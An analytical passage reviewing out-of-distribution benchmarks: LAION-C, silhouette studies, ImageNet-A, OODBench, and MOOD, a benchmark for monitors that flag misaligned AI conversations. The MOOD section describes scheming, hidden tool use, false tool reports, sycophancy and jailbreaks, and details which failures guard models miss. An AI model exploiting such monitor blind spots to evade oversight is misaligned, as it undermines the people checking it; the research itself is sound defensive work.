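The best people and the best networks scored about the same on the first three distortions, and the networks were far ahead on the other three. Averaged over all six, the best network, a version of EVA, got 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o got 54.1%, and ResNet-50, an older design trained only on ImageNet, got 19.9%. Li and colleagues see this as a turning point, because people had easily beaten networks on distorted images only a few years earlier.

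The "best person" is a weaker baseline than the name suggests. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people attempted each one, and the 55.2% combines the top scorers from six small groups. With 300 images per person and distortion, each score also has a margin of error of five or six points, which is more than the gap between people and networks on any of the first three distortions. The students also had only a few seconds per image, and someone who could study a mosaic for a minute and step back from the screen might well do better.

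None of this could explain a lead of 35 to 40 points on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes. Some networks, including EVA, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which may partly explain the lead because it prepares them for photographs covered in shapes. Li and colleagues also suspect that networks use the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, some water may still be visible between them, and with 16 classes to choose from, water strongly suggests a boat. Covering the object completely and checking how often the network still names it would show how much of its score comes from such hints.

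People and networks also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and a and b are the two accuracies. Suppose a network is right on 80% of the images and a person on 60%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of images. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

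The κ between people and networks was mostly below about 0.4, similar to what earlier studies had found for older models. The networks had become far more accurate without making more human-like mistakes. In one case, GPT-4o called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly and explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. Its wrong answers on Stickers typically named something on the stickers.

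But low values of κ are hard to interpret here. Only one person saw each image, so the study can't show how often two people fail on the same images, which would be the natural comparison. κ also can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. In the example above, the network and the person must disagree on at least 20% of the images, which limits κ to 0.55. On Luminance Checkerboard, κ between a network with 98.6% accuracy and a person with 53.1% could not exceed 0.03, even if the person also failed on every image that the network got wrong.

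### Recognition by outline alone

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 seems to contradict the LAION-C result. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and their team compared people with more than 200 networks. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall shape. The networks consistently did worse than people when they had only the silhouette to go on, and no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions.

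The two results are compatible, because LAION-C rarely leaves a network with only the shape. Stickers and Geometric Shapes leave patches of the original photograph, and Luminance Checkerboard leaves all of its fine detail. Vertical Lines comes closest to testing shape, since it removes the texture, though it keeps the colours. People beat every network at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The networks lead people by a large margin only on distortions that leave some of the original texture.

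Other recent studies also found that people outperformed networks when images showed little more than an object's outline. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented outlines of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained very accurate even when the outlines were highly fragmented, while most networks were near chance. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used objects with the shape of one category and the texture of another. When only the outline showed the shape, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and five leading networks did so in 35%. The tasks differed because the researchers told only the people which cue to use, but the networks would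 have reached only 61% even if naming the texture had also counted as correct.

These failures are further evidence that images can be difficult for a network without being new to it. Silhouettes are common on road signs, in logos and in clip art, so the training data of a network trained on web images almost certainly includes many of them. If the network still performs poorly on silhouettes, unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the reason.

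There is less agreement on the cause. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the *iScience* paper calls the problem structural and not a matter of data, but also that the paper's leading explanation is training on large collections in which texture reliably predicts the label. Comparing trained networks can't really show which explanation is right. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, blames the design of convolutional networks, which build an image from small neighbouring patches, and argues that more data won't help. LAION-C offers little support for that view, though it isn't a pure test of shape. The largest convolutional network in its main results got 53.4% on Vertical Lines, almost the same as EVA's 53.6%.

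Training may matter more than Kayyam allows, at least for other designs. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks matched human accuracy in 3D perception experiments after training on sequences of views with information about the viewer's movement. This makes it risky to assume that networks in general can't learn shape, though it doesn't overturn the *iScience* result, because inferring an object's structure is a different task from naming a silhouette.

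### From artificial distortions to failures in use

LAION-C's six strange distortions include mosaics made of butterflies, which no deployed camera will photograph. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stand-in for surprises that nobody can list in advance, on the theory that a model that copes with these six distortions will probably cope with others. Comparing LAION-C with ImageNet-C gives some evidence for this. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, meaning they agreed on which of two models was better for about 83% of pairs. The two benchmarks' distortions look nothing alike, so some of what makes a model robust to one set apparently carries over to the other.

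*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found something similar using a score for how well a model recognises the overall arrangement of a shape. The score also predicted robustness to noise and how much a model relied on the foreground of a picture. But this again shows one laboratory test predicting others. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on most tests, which could produce such correlations without any special link between the tests.

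LAION-C reveals differences between models that ordinary accuracy misses. One convolutional network and one version of CLIP scored 87.6% and 88.3% on undistorted ImageNet photographs, but 42.3% and 57.8% on LAION-C. Li and colleagues also report that the scores of nine models trained on LAION varied more on LAION-C than on other OOD benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 10. Some of that spread probably comes from mixing weak and strong distortions. For the four LAION-trained models in the paper's main results, the overall scores have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

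It is unclear whether these differences matter in use, because Li and colleagues did not compare LAION-C scores with the failures of any deployed system. The main reason for doubt is that models may rely on backgrounds. A network that recognises a half-hidden boat by the water around it gets full credit on LAION-C. In a harbour camera that has to notice a car in the water, the same reliance would be a serious fault, and a high score on Stickers could even be a sign of it.

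The scores are also out of date, since the newest models compared, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024. The human results are still useful as a fixed reference for newer models, provided those models haven't trained on the published images.

A builder with access to a real system could test the link directly. Suppose the operator of the harbour camera has kept a few hundred images that caused problems, from spray on the lens to floating furniture. The builder could run about 20 models on those images and check whether LAION-C scores predict the error rates better than accuracy on clean photographs does. If they don't, the LAION-C distortions measure something this operator doesn't need.

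## Selecting inputs that existing models get wrong

A benchmark builder can use existing models to help find difficult real photographs instead of inventing distortions. The builder collects a large pool of real inputs, runs one or more reference models on them and keeps the inputs the models get wrong. People then review these and remove any that are unclear or wrongly labelled.

The main attraction is that people have to check only a small part of the pool. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which tests language models for social bias, notes that a shorter list also spares the checkers some distress, because the candidates are offensive stereotypes and the checkers usually belong to the groups described.

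Researchers first used this kind of filtering on text. AFLite, the method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), trains simple models on random parts of a dataset, scores each remaining item by how reliably those models predict its label, and removes the most predictable items. The aim is to remove questions a model can answer by a shortcut, such as a word that usually goes with one answer.

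### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied the method to photographs and kept only the hardest ones. They chose 200 ImageNet categories where a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.

The researchers filtered the photographs by running two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. Some confusions were very common, such as Persian cat with lynx, so they kept at most 15 examples of each. Graduate students who had memorised the categories then picked clear pictures that showed only one category.

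For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, from which the students chose 80. The full dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs, and the students could identify about 90% of them.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% accuracy on standard ImageNet pictures of these categories. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% on ImageNet-A, as expected, because very similar networks had been used to filter the images. But networks with other designs also did badly, including AlexNet (1.77%), DenseNet-121 (2.16%) and VGG-16 (2.63%). Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt this would happen, because text items filtered to fool one language model did not reliably fool others. The photographs suggested that the networks all relied heavily on colour, texture and background,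 and so associated a bird feeder with "hummingbird".

The usual remedies did little to raise accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on images repainted in other styles added 0.13 points, and first training on about 14 million labelled images raised accuracy to 11.41%. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%. Newer designs did better: Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, reached 28.2%. The DeiT-base result dates from 2021, so it doesn't show how a current model would do.

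The 2.17% figure understates ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult-looking photographs from the web, because filtering removed the ones that networks classified correctly. Only 11% of the dragonfly pictures remained after filtering with two networks, and some of those were probably unclear or mislabelled. Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. ResNet-50 is normally much better than AlexNet, but the two score almost the same on ImageNet-A. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related effect for text. On two of four datasets, a stronger filter model left fewer items, so the content of the test depended on which model was used for filtering.

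ImageNet-A is probably OOD for a network trained on ImageNet, since its photographs come from different websites. Its Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet's validation set is about 50, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. Some of that distance may come from the filter, though. Measuring an unfiltered sample of the same downloads would show how much.

The same paper includes a detection test, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 pictures from categories outside the standard thousand. The researchers kept pictures that ResNet-50 had confidently put into a familiar category, then scored detectors that use low confidence to flag unfamiliar pictures. ResNet-50 did no better than chance, as expected, since the pictures were selected for its mistakes. The more useful result is that other networks did only slightly better.

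### How OODBench chooses its items

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses filtering to test vision-language models. Its images come from COCO and LVIS, two public collections of everyday photographs, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, two public collections of street scenes photographed from cars. LVIS has finer categories than COCO. Each item pairs an image with the name of an object in it, such as a photograph of a living room with the word "book".

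One approach counts a picture and an object in it as an out-of-distribution pair if the object is neither a main subject of the picture nor related to one, or if the object has an unusual form, like a skateboard made of cake. The reasoning is that training texts mostly describe main subjects, so a model gets little practice connecting other objects with words.

To find such pairs automatically, they use CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that links images with text. Each model scores every image-label pair and flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or if another label scores higher for the same image. Suppose a photograph has the labels "person", "bottle" and "book", with scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.03. Both rules flag "book". The second rule also flags "bottle" because "person" scores higher, even though the photograph does show a bottle.

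Only one label can rank first, so the rule as written will always flag some objects in a photograph with several labelled ones. It therefore mostly separates the main subject from everything else in the picture.

Pairs that one model flags form the simple set, and pairs that both flag form the hard set. Lin and colleagues then checked a sample by hand. They report about 22,000 and 18,000 yes-or-no questions in the two sets. Each pair has two questions, so the sets contain about 11,000 and 9,000 pairs.

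The justification for using these scores comes from how CLIP learns. In training, it sees a picture with a batch of texts, only one of which belongs to the picture, and has to give that text the highest score. The best strategy is to score each text by how much more likely it is with this picture than in general:

f(x, c) = τ × log[p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x)

Here x is the picture, c is the text, τ is a positive constant, and b(x) depends only on the picture. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. If 1% of all captions mention a book, but 8% of captions for pictures like this one do, the logarithm is log 8, or about 2.1. If only 0.5% of captions for such pictures mention a book, it is log 0.5, or about −0.7. A book on a shelf behind a family may be visible and still have a low value, because hardly anyone describing the picture would mention it.

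The formula holds only for an ideally trained model. It supports the ranking rule well, since b(x) is the same for every label of one picture and cancels out. It gives less support to a fixed threshold, which compares labels across pictures with different values of b(x).

### Results on the flagged pairs

For each pair, the models answered whether the image contains the object and whether it does not contain it. The comparison set consists of random pairs without the flagged ones. These are the results for five of the ten models, in per cent:

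| Model | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Recall, comparison | Recall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 93.5 | 57.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 93.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 71.0 |

All ten models were 22 to 33 points less accurate on the hard set than on the comparison set. Recall, the share of questions with the answer "yes" that a model gets right, fell by 24 to 44 points for eight of the models. (For the other two, precision and recall seem to be swapped in the main table, judging by the results for the separate collections.) Nine models did worse on the hard set than on the simple set, but Qwen2.5-VL did better (68.7% against 64.7%).

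Recall is more informative than accuracy because accuracy counts some wrong answers as correct. The scoring program checks only for the word "yes" or "no". In one published example, GPT-4o gave the same reply to both questions about a picture with a book in it: "No, the image does not contain a book." This counts as correct for the second question because the expected answer is "no". A model that overlooks every object and always answers "no" would therefore get 50% accuracy.

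On the hard questions from LVIS, all ten models scored below 50%. Always answering "no" can't produce a score that low, so the models must often have answered both questions as if the object were absent. When all ten models answer that an object is absent, the label may be wrong or the object may be too small to see. Human accuracy on the same questions, like the 90% for ImageNet-A, would help determine whether either is true here.

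Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10 points for Gemini and InternVL2 and 9 for InternVL2.5, but made little difference to LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. On the comparison set, it lowered accuracy by 20 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 14 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o lost accuracy almost entirely on questions with the answer "no", where it fell from 88% to 63%. In one example from Cityscapes, GPT-4o was asked whether a street scene does *not* contain a person, and it began its reply with "Yes, the image contains people." It identified the people correctly but got the question wrong. So some of the effect of step-by-step prompting seems to come from trouble with negated questions, which has little to do with unfamiliar objects.

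The gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between comparison images and hard ones was smaller on harder tasks. Its accuracy was 94.8% on comparison images and 76.4% on hard ones when recognising objects, 48.3% and 36.0% when counting them, and 30.8% and 24.4% when it also had to compare two counts. Counting was evidently difficult for it even without filtering.

### Whether the items are out of distribution

There are good reasons to doubt that OODBench's items are OOD. The pictures come from public collections that many developers use for training, and most of the objects are as common as books and cars. The COCO items come from the collection's validation set, which is the same kind of source as its training set, so they are in-distribution by the usual definition for a model trained on COCO. OODBench classes them as "unfamiliar" based on the scores of two other models.

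Selection alone can also produce the drop in accuracy. Imagine a single collection of 10,000 objects, 8,000 clear and 2,000 small or half hidden. Every model recognises 95% of the clear ones and 50% of the others, and within each group the models' errors are independent. Two models do the filtering, and a third takes the test:

| Set | Clear objects | Small or half-hidden objects | Third model's accuracy |
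|---|---|---|---|
| Neither filter model fails | 7,220 | 500 | 92% |
| One fails | 760 | 1,000 | 69% |
| Both fail | 20 | 500 | 52% |

The third model gets 86% of the whole collection right, and none of the collection is OOD. Yet its scores follow much the same pattern as GPT-4o's 92%, 73% and 65%. Removing the flagged items widens the gap, because the remaining comparison set is easier than the whole collection. OODBench may still contain a real shift, but the drop in scores is not evidence of one.

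The comparison set, which the paper describes as random pairings of images and categories, may also be easier because some pairings could name objects that are clearly absent from the picture, such as a giraffe in a living room.

Lin and colleagues also chose settings by looking at test results. The tested models were most accurate with one scoring model and less accurate with two, and accuracy rose again for most of them with three. Lin and colleagues chose two because they considered it closest to what is OOD for large models, but their evidence for this was the low accuracy itself. They chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because it gave the largest gap between the simple and hard sets for Llama-3.2-Vision, which is also one of the ten models in the main results.

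### The evidence from 50 other models

Lin and colleagues respond to the objection that their items are merely difficult, starting with training data. They applied their flagging rules to COCO's training photographs, then searched the texts that accompany those photographs in the training data of 50 models. They counted a photograph and its flagged object as a familiar pair if any of the photograph's texts mentioned the object. The upper confidence limit on the share of familiar pairs was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models, but at most 2% for only 27.

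They infer that at least 89% of comparable models would find the data OOD. But the 50 models come from only 14 families, and the appendix lists only 49 models. InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 account for 13 of them. Versions of one model usually share most of their training data, so their results are far from independent. If each family counts once and 13 of the 14 find the data OOD, the same calculation gives at least 66%.

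Only two of the ten models in the main results, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, are among the 50. Most of the others have secret or poorly documented training data. DeepSeek-VL is missing because it did not train on COCO, so its overlap would automatically have been zero.

A bigger problem is that the search shows only how rarely the accompanying texts mentioned the flagged object. All 50 models had trained on COCO, so they had seen many of these photographs. A model can also learn what a book looks like from thousands of other pictures, so a book in the background isn't unfamiliar to it just because no caption mentions it.

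The reply then describes a statistical test that found practically no difference between the flagged pairs from COCO's training photographs and those from its validation photographs. The researchers needed the test because they had searched for the training photographs but tested the models on the validation ones. However, the same rules should give similar results on two parts of one collection. If anything, the test supports the view that the benchmark's photographs are in-distribution.

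For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret, the paper uses the models' behaviour as evidence. Both did worse on the flagged pairs, and the drop was larger than in any of 2,000 random reshufflings of the data and about as large as for the two InternVL models. This shows that the drop is real, but the third model in the invented example would behave the same way.

The most interesting part of the reply compares OODBench with another way of finding difficult items. Lin and colleagues used YOLOv8, a network that locates objects, to pick hard examples from COCO. These are some of the accuracies on COCO, in per cent:

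| Model | Comparison set | OODBench hard set | Hard examples from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9 | 74.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.9 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemini | 91.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 |
| InternVL2 | 92.8 | 65.2 | 85.1 |

Across nine models, the drops were more uniform on OODBench than on the YOLOv8 examples, and the two sets of drops correlated at −0.65. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO pairs, about 4%, were also among the YOLOv8 examples. The researchers conclude that OODBench captures a real distribution shift and that the YOLOv8 examples are difficult but in-distribution.

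The results show that the two sets differ, but two filters with different weaknesses would also pick different items. The results are a better reason to be cautious about rankings, because LLaVA-NeXT beats Gemini by 8 points on one set and loses by 29 on the other, although both sets consist of difficult objects from the same collection.

### Using a filtered test

A filtered test is good for finding weaknesses that models share, even if the items aren't all strictly OOD. OODBench gives decent evidence that vision-language models overlook objects that aren't the main subject of a picture, which would be a serious fault in a car that must notice a pedestrian at the edge of the road. The result is fairly stable across similar filters. When the researchers replaced one or both scoring models with others that learn in a similar way, the accuracy of four tested models on COCO changed by at most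 2.2 points.

The next step would be to test the suspected weakness on new photographs that no model has filtered. A benchmark builder could photograph the same book in the middle of a table and on a distant shelf, with other objects around it, and compare how often models detect it. If they miss it mainly when it is small, the cause is probably difficulty resolving small objects. If they miss it at the same size whenever something else dominates the scene, the explanation based on main subjects becomes much more plausible.

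The hard set can't be used to estimate how often a model fails, because the filter has removed most of the items the model gets right. To estimate that rate too, a builder can keep a random sample of the unfiltered pool. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) does something close to this for a dataset of moral judgements, using the hardest items as one test and a sample of the rest as another. If the builder knows what share of the pool each set represents, weighting the scores by those shares gives the overall accuracy. In the invented collection, the shares are 77.2%, 17.6% and 5.2%, and the weighted average of 92%, 69% and 52% is again 86%.

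## Withholding known failures from training to imitate unknown ones

Filtering finds inputs that existing models get wrong, but it can't show whether the models fail because those inputs are new to them. A benchmark builder who also trains the model can control this by withholding examples of a well-known failure from the training data, so that the failure is new to the model.

Withholding known failures is especially useful for testing guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation between a user and an AI system and flag it if it looks unsafe. Developers train them on large safety datasets that cover many kinds of failure. To test a finished guard model on unknown failures, a researcher would first have to discover several new kinds, and developers would probably add those to the next version's training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compares such classifiers,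 keeps nine datasets out of training, but this split applies only to the detectors its researchers trained themselves.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid the problem with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. A method tested on MOOD must use only the benchmark's training data and a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to behave. The training data leave out seven known types of failure, which make up the test.

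### How MOOD separates training from testing

MOOD's main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. A language model was instructed to write replies at a particular level of harm, and another model then judged how harmful each reply was. A second set of 533,620 ordinary examples is for training models to follow instructions.

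These are the seven withheld types, with the number of test conversations:

- jailbreaks, in which the user phrases a harmful request so as to get around a model's safety training (583)
- false reports about tools, as when software returns an error and the assistant announces that the user's new playlist is ready (1,458)
- hidden tool use, such as sending the user's data to someone else without saying so (1,488)
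- insecure code, which has security holes that the user didn't ask for (1,998)
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection (1,006)
- extreme sycophancy, or flattery at the expense of the truth (2,203)
- controlling behaviour, in which the assistant subtly pushes users towards choices that harm them (1,499)

In the first four types, the prompts are unlike those in training. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the replies are unusual.

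To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues described the defining feature of each type to a language model, which looked for that feature in samples of the training and test data. It found the feature in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, the match rate was below 1% in only 8 of 14 cases (seven types in two training sets), though Feng and colleagues describe it as usually below 1%. The highest rate was 7.8%, for controlling behaviour in the guard models' training set, which would be about 6,600 conversations if the sample is representative.

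They attribute most of these matches to the judge's mistakes, and they may well be right, but all the mistakes they publish are the opposite kind, where the judge rejected a test conversation. Guard models also recognise controlling behaviour better than any other withheld type, as one would expect if some examples had leaked into training. A little leakage may be enough, since Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training images kept a network's errors low. Good results on controlling behaviour are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than good results on the other types.

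MOOD measures a monitor's recall on each type of failure at a false-alarm rate of 1% on safe in-distribution conversations. The test set has 2,160 such conversations, so the threshold depends on the 22 or so with the highest scores. On new safe conversations from the same source, the false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.6% and 1.4%.

### What the guard models miss

Feng and colleagues trained guard models from six pretrained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This table gives recall in per cent for the one based on Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion, alone and with two OOD detectors:

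| Failure type | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
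| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the seven new types | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The guard model's recall is 90.8% on new examples of familiar failures, which is what an ordinary test would measure. On the failure types withheld from training, its recall ranges from zero to 82.7%, averaging 57% on the three types with familiar prompts and 12% on the four with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar prompts may explain the lower recall, but three of those four types also involve tools or code, which could be the reason instead.

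The paper's averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include the familiar failures. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* describes its overall score as an average over only the new types, but its figures match the average over all eight types. For the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector, the leaderboard lists 17.4% recall on false reports about tools, while the paper lists 2.7%, so that result is worth rerunning.

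Two other kinds of monitor did no better overall. One combined five guard models and used their highest score, in the hope that the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. Their scores were so similar that the group averaged 29.5% on the new types, slightly less than a single guard model.

The other was a model trained only to follow instructions, which rated each conversation from 0 to 100 against a set of written principles. With five of the six pretrained models, it caught no failures of any type. Feng and colleagues attribute its poor results to the low ratings it sometimes gave safe conversations. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can catch any failures without too many false alarms. But with Gemma 2 9B, it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, about five times as much as the guard model.

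### How the two detectors work

The perplexity detector measures how surprising the text of a conversation is. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict the safe training conversations, one word or piece of a word at a time. The usual definition of perplexity for a text with n pieces is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ])

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first piece, and so on. Suppose a conversation has 200 pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The perplexity is then 2. If a short lie makes ten of those pieces very surprising, with a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises only to 2.4. If flattery makes 100 of them somewhat surprising, with a probability of 0.1 each, it rises to 4.5.

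Word-level perplexity explains why the detector helps with sycophancy but not with false reports about tools. Feng and colleagues found that many of the flattering words had high perplexity, but very few words in the conversation with a false report did.

The Mahalanobis detector, a relative of the image detectors described earlier, uses the guard model's internal activity. It measures how far a conversation is from the average safe training conversation:

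D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the guard model's last-layer activation at the end of the conversation, μ is its average over the safe training conversations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose two features are independent, and safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. A conversation five units from the average on only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while one five units away on only the second has a distance of 5.

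Using the pretrained model's activity instead of the guard model's lowered average recall on the new types from 38.1% to 32.1%.

To see why the detector helps more with some types than with others, Feng and colleagues plotted the activity of their largest guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, mostly lay along one line. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour lay near the same line, and adding the detector raised recall on them relatively little. The relative gains were much larger for the tool and code failures, which lay far from the line.

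However, relative gains are not very informative when recall starts near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. In percentage points, the detector helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. The plot may explain why the detector reacts at all to tools and code, but not why the combined monitor still misses more than 96% of those failures.

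The guard model's score and the detector's score are on different scales, so the combined monitor uses a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar failures, so the withheld types play no part in the tuning. When they use both detectors, they first average the two scores, so a detector that doesn't react to a failure can cancel out one that does. On hidden tool use, the Mahalanobis detector alone raised recall to 8.5%, but adding perplexity brought it back down to 2.2%.

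Adding both detectors raised average recall on the new types by 6 to 9 points for five of the six guard models, but by only 0.4 points for the largest, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain also depends on the false-alarm rate. When the 9-billion-parameter monitor is allowed to flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, the published average, which includes familiar failures, rises only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

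Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard model with detectors beats one 20 times larger without them. This is true of the Qwen models, where the smallest averages 29.9% on the new types with both detectors and the largest averages 28.5% alone, but not of the Gemma models, where the same figures are 27.4% and 32.9%. The researchers suspect their settings didn't suit the largest Gemma model, but better settings would presumably put it further ahead.

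### False alarms on harmless conversations

Unusual conversations can be harmless, so MOOD includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The 9-billion-parameter guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity detector and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector.

Even a small amount of harmless but unfamiliar traffic would then greatly increase the overall false-alarm rate. If 2% of a service's safe conversations were in Swahili and the rest were familiar, the overall rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%.

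After Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to its training data, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, and its average recall on failures stayed the same. In the example, the overall false-alarm rate would fall to 1.1%. They conclude that developers can remove such false alarms very easily.

That is too optimistic, although the improvement from 20 examples is impressive. A rate of 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and someone has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation and check the examples by hand. MOOD also has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment can't show whether the detector would still catch them once Swahili looks familiar to it. The guard model's perfect record is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may hardly react to Swahili at all.

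More seriously, MOOD has no test of harmless tool use or secure code. The safe conversations that set the threshold come from general chat prompts, which probably contain little of either. A monitor that flagged every conversation with code or a tool call could therefore catch every failure of three types while keeping its measured false-alarm rate low. Harmless conversations with code and tool calls would be a good addition to the benchmark.

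### Training on more kinds of failure

Developers train real guard models on many more types of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and enough variety might teach a model to recognise new types. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the withheld types into the training data.

Similarities between some of the types make the results harder to interpret. When the 9-billion-parameter model also trained on hidden tool use, its recall on false reports about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, probably more because the two types are similar than because the training data was more varied. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the other six types. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one of those types added, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model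 with all six types added. Both can benefit from a similar type in the training data, but only the all-but-one model can learn from the combination of types.

These are the results in per cent for Gemma 2 9B:

| Withheld type | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
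| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Mean | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Varied training data greatly improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use, but barely improved or even worsened detection of the other types. The other guard models gave similarly mixed results. Across six models and seven types, all-but-one had the higher recall in 19 cases and the union in 22, with one tie. For every model, all-but-one caught more scheming but less controlling behaviour than the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

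The comparison favours the union, though, because each of its six guard models may flag 1% of safe conversations. Together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. Letting the original guard model flag 2% instead of 1% raises its published average from 38.8% to 44.1%. A fairer test would set the six thresholds so that the models together flag 1%, and variety would probably look better under those conditions.

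More varied training also raised average recall more than the OOD detectors did. For all six models, the all-but-one average on the new types was higher than the average with both detectors added (51.8% against 39.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model). Part of this lead comes from the two similar tool failures, and without them it shrinks to 58.3% against 54.3%. Neither method helps much with insecure code. A developer who has examples of more failures should train on them and could then add a detector, though Feng and colleagues did not test that combination.

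### Other ways to withhold failures

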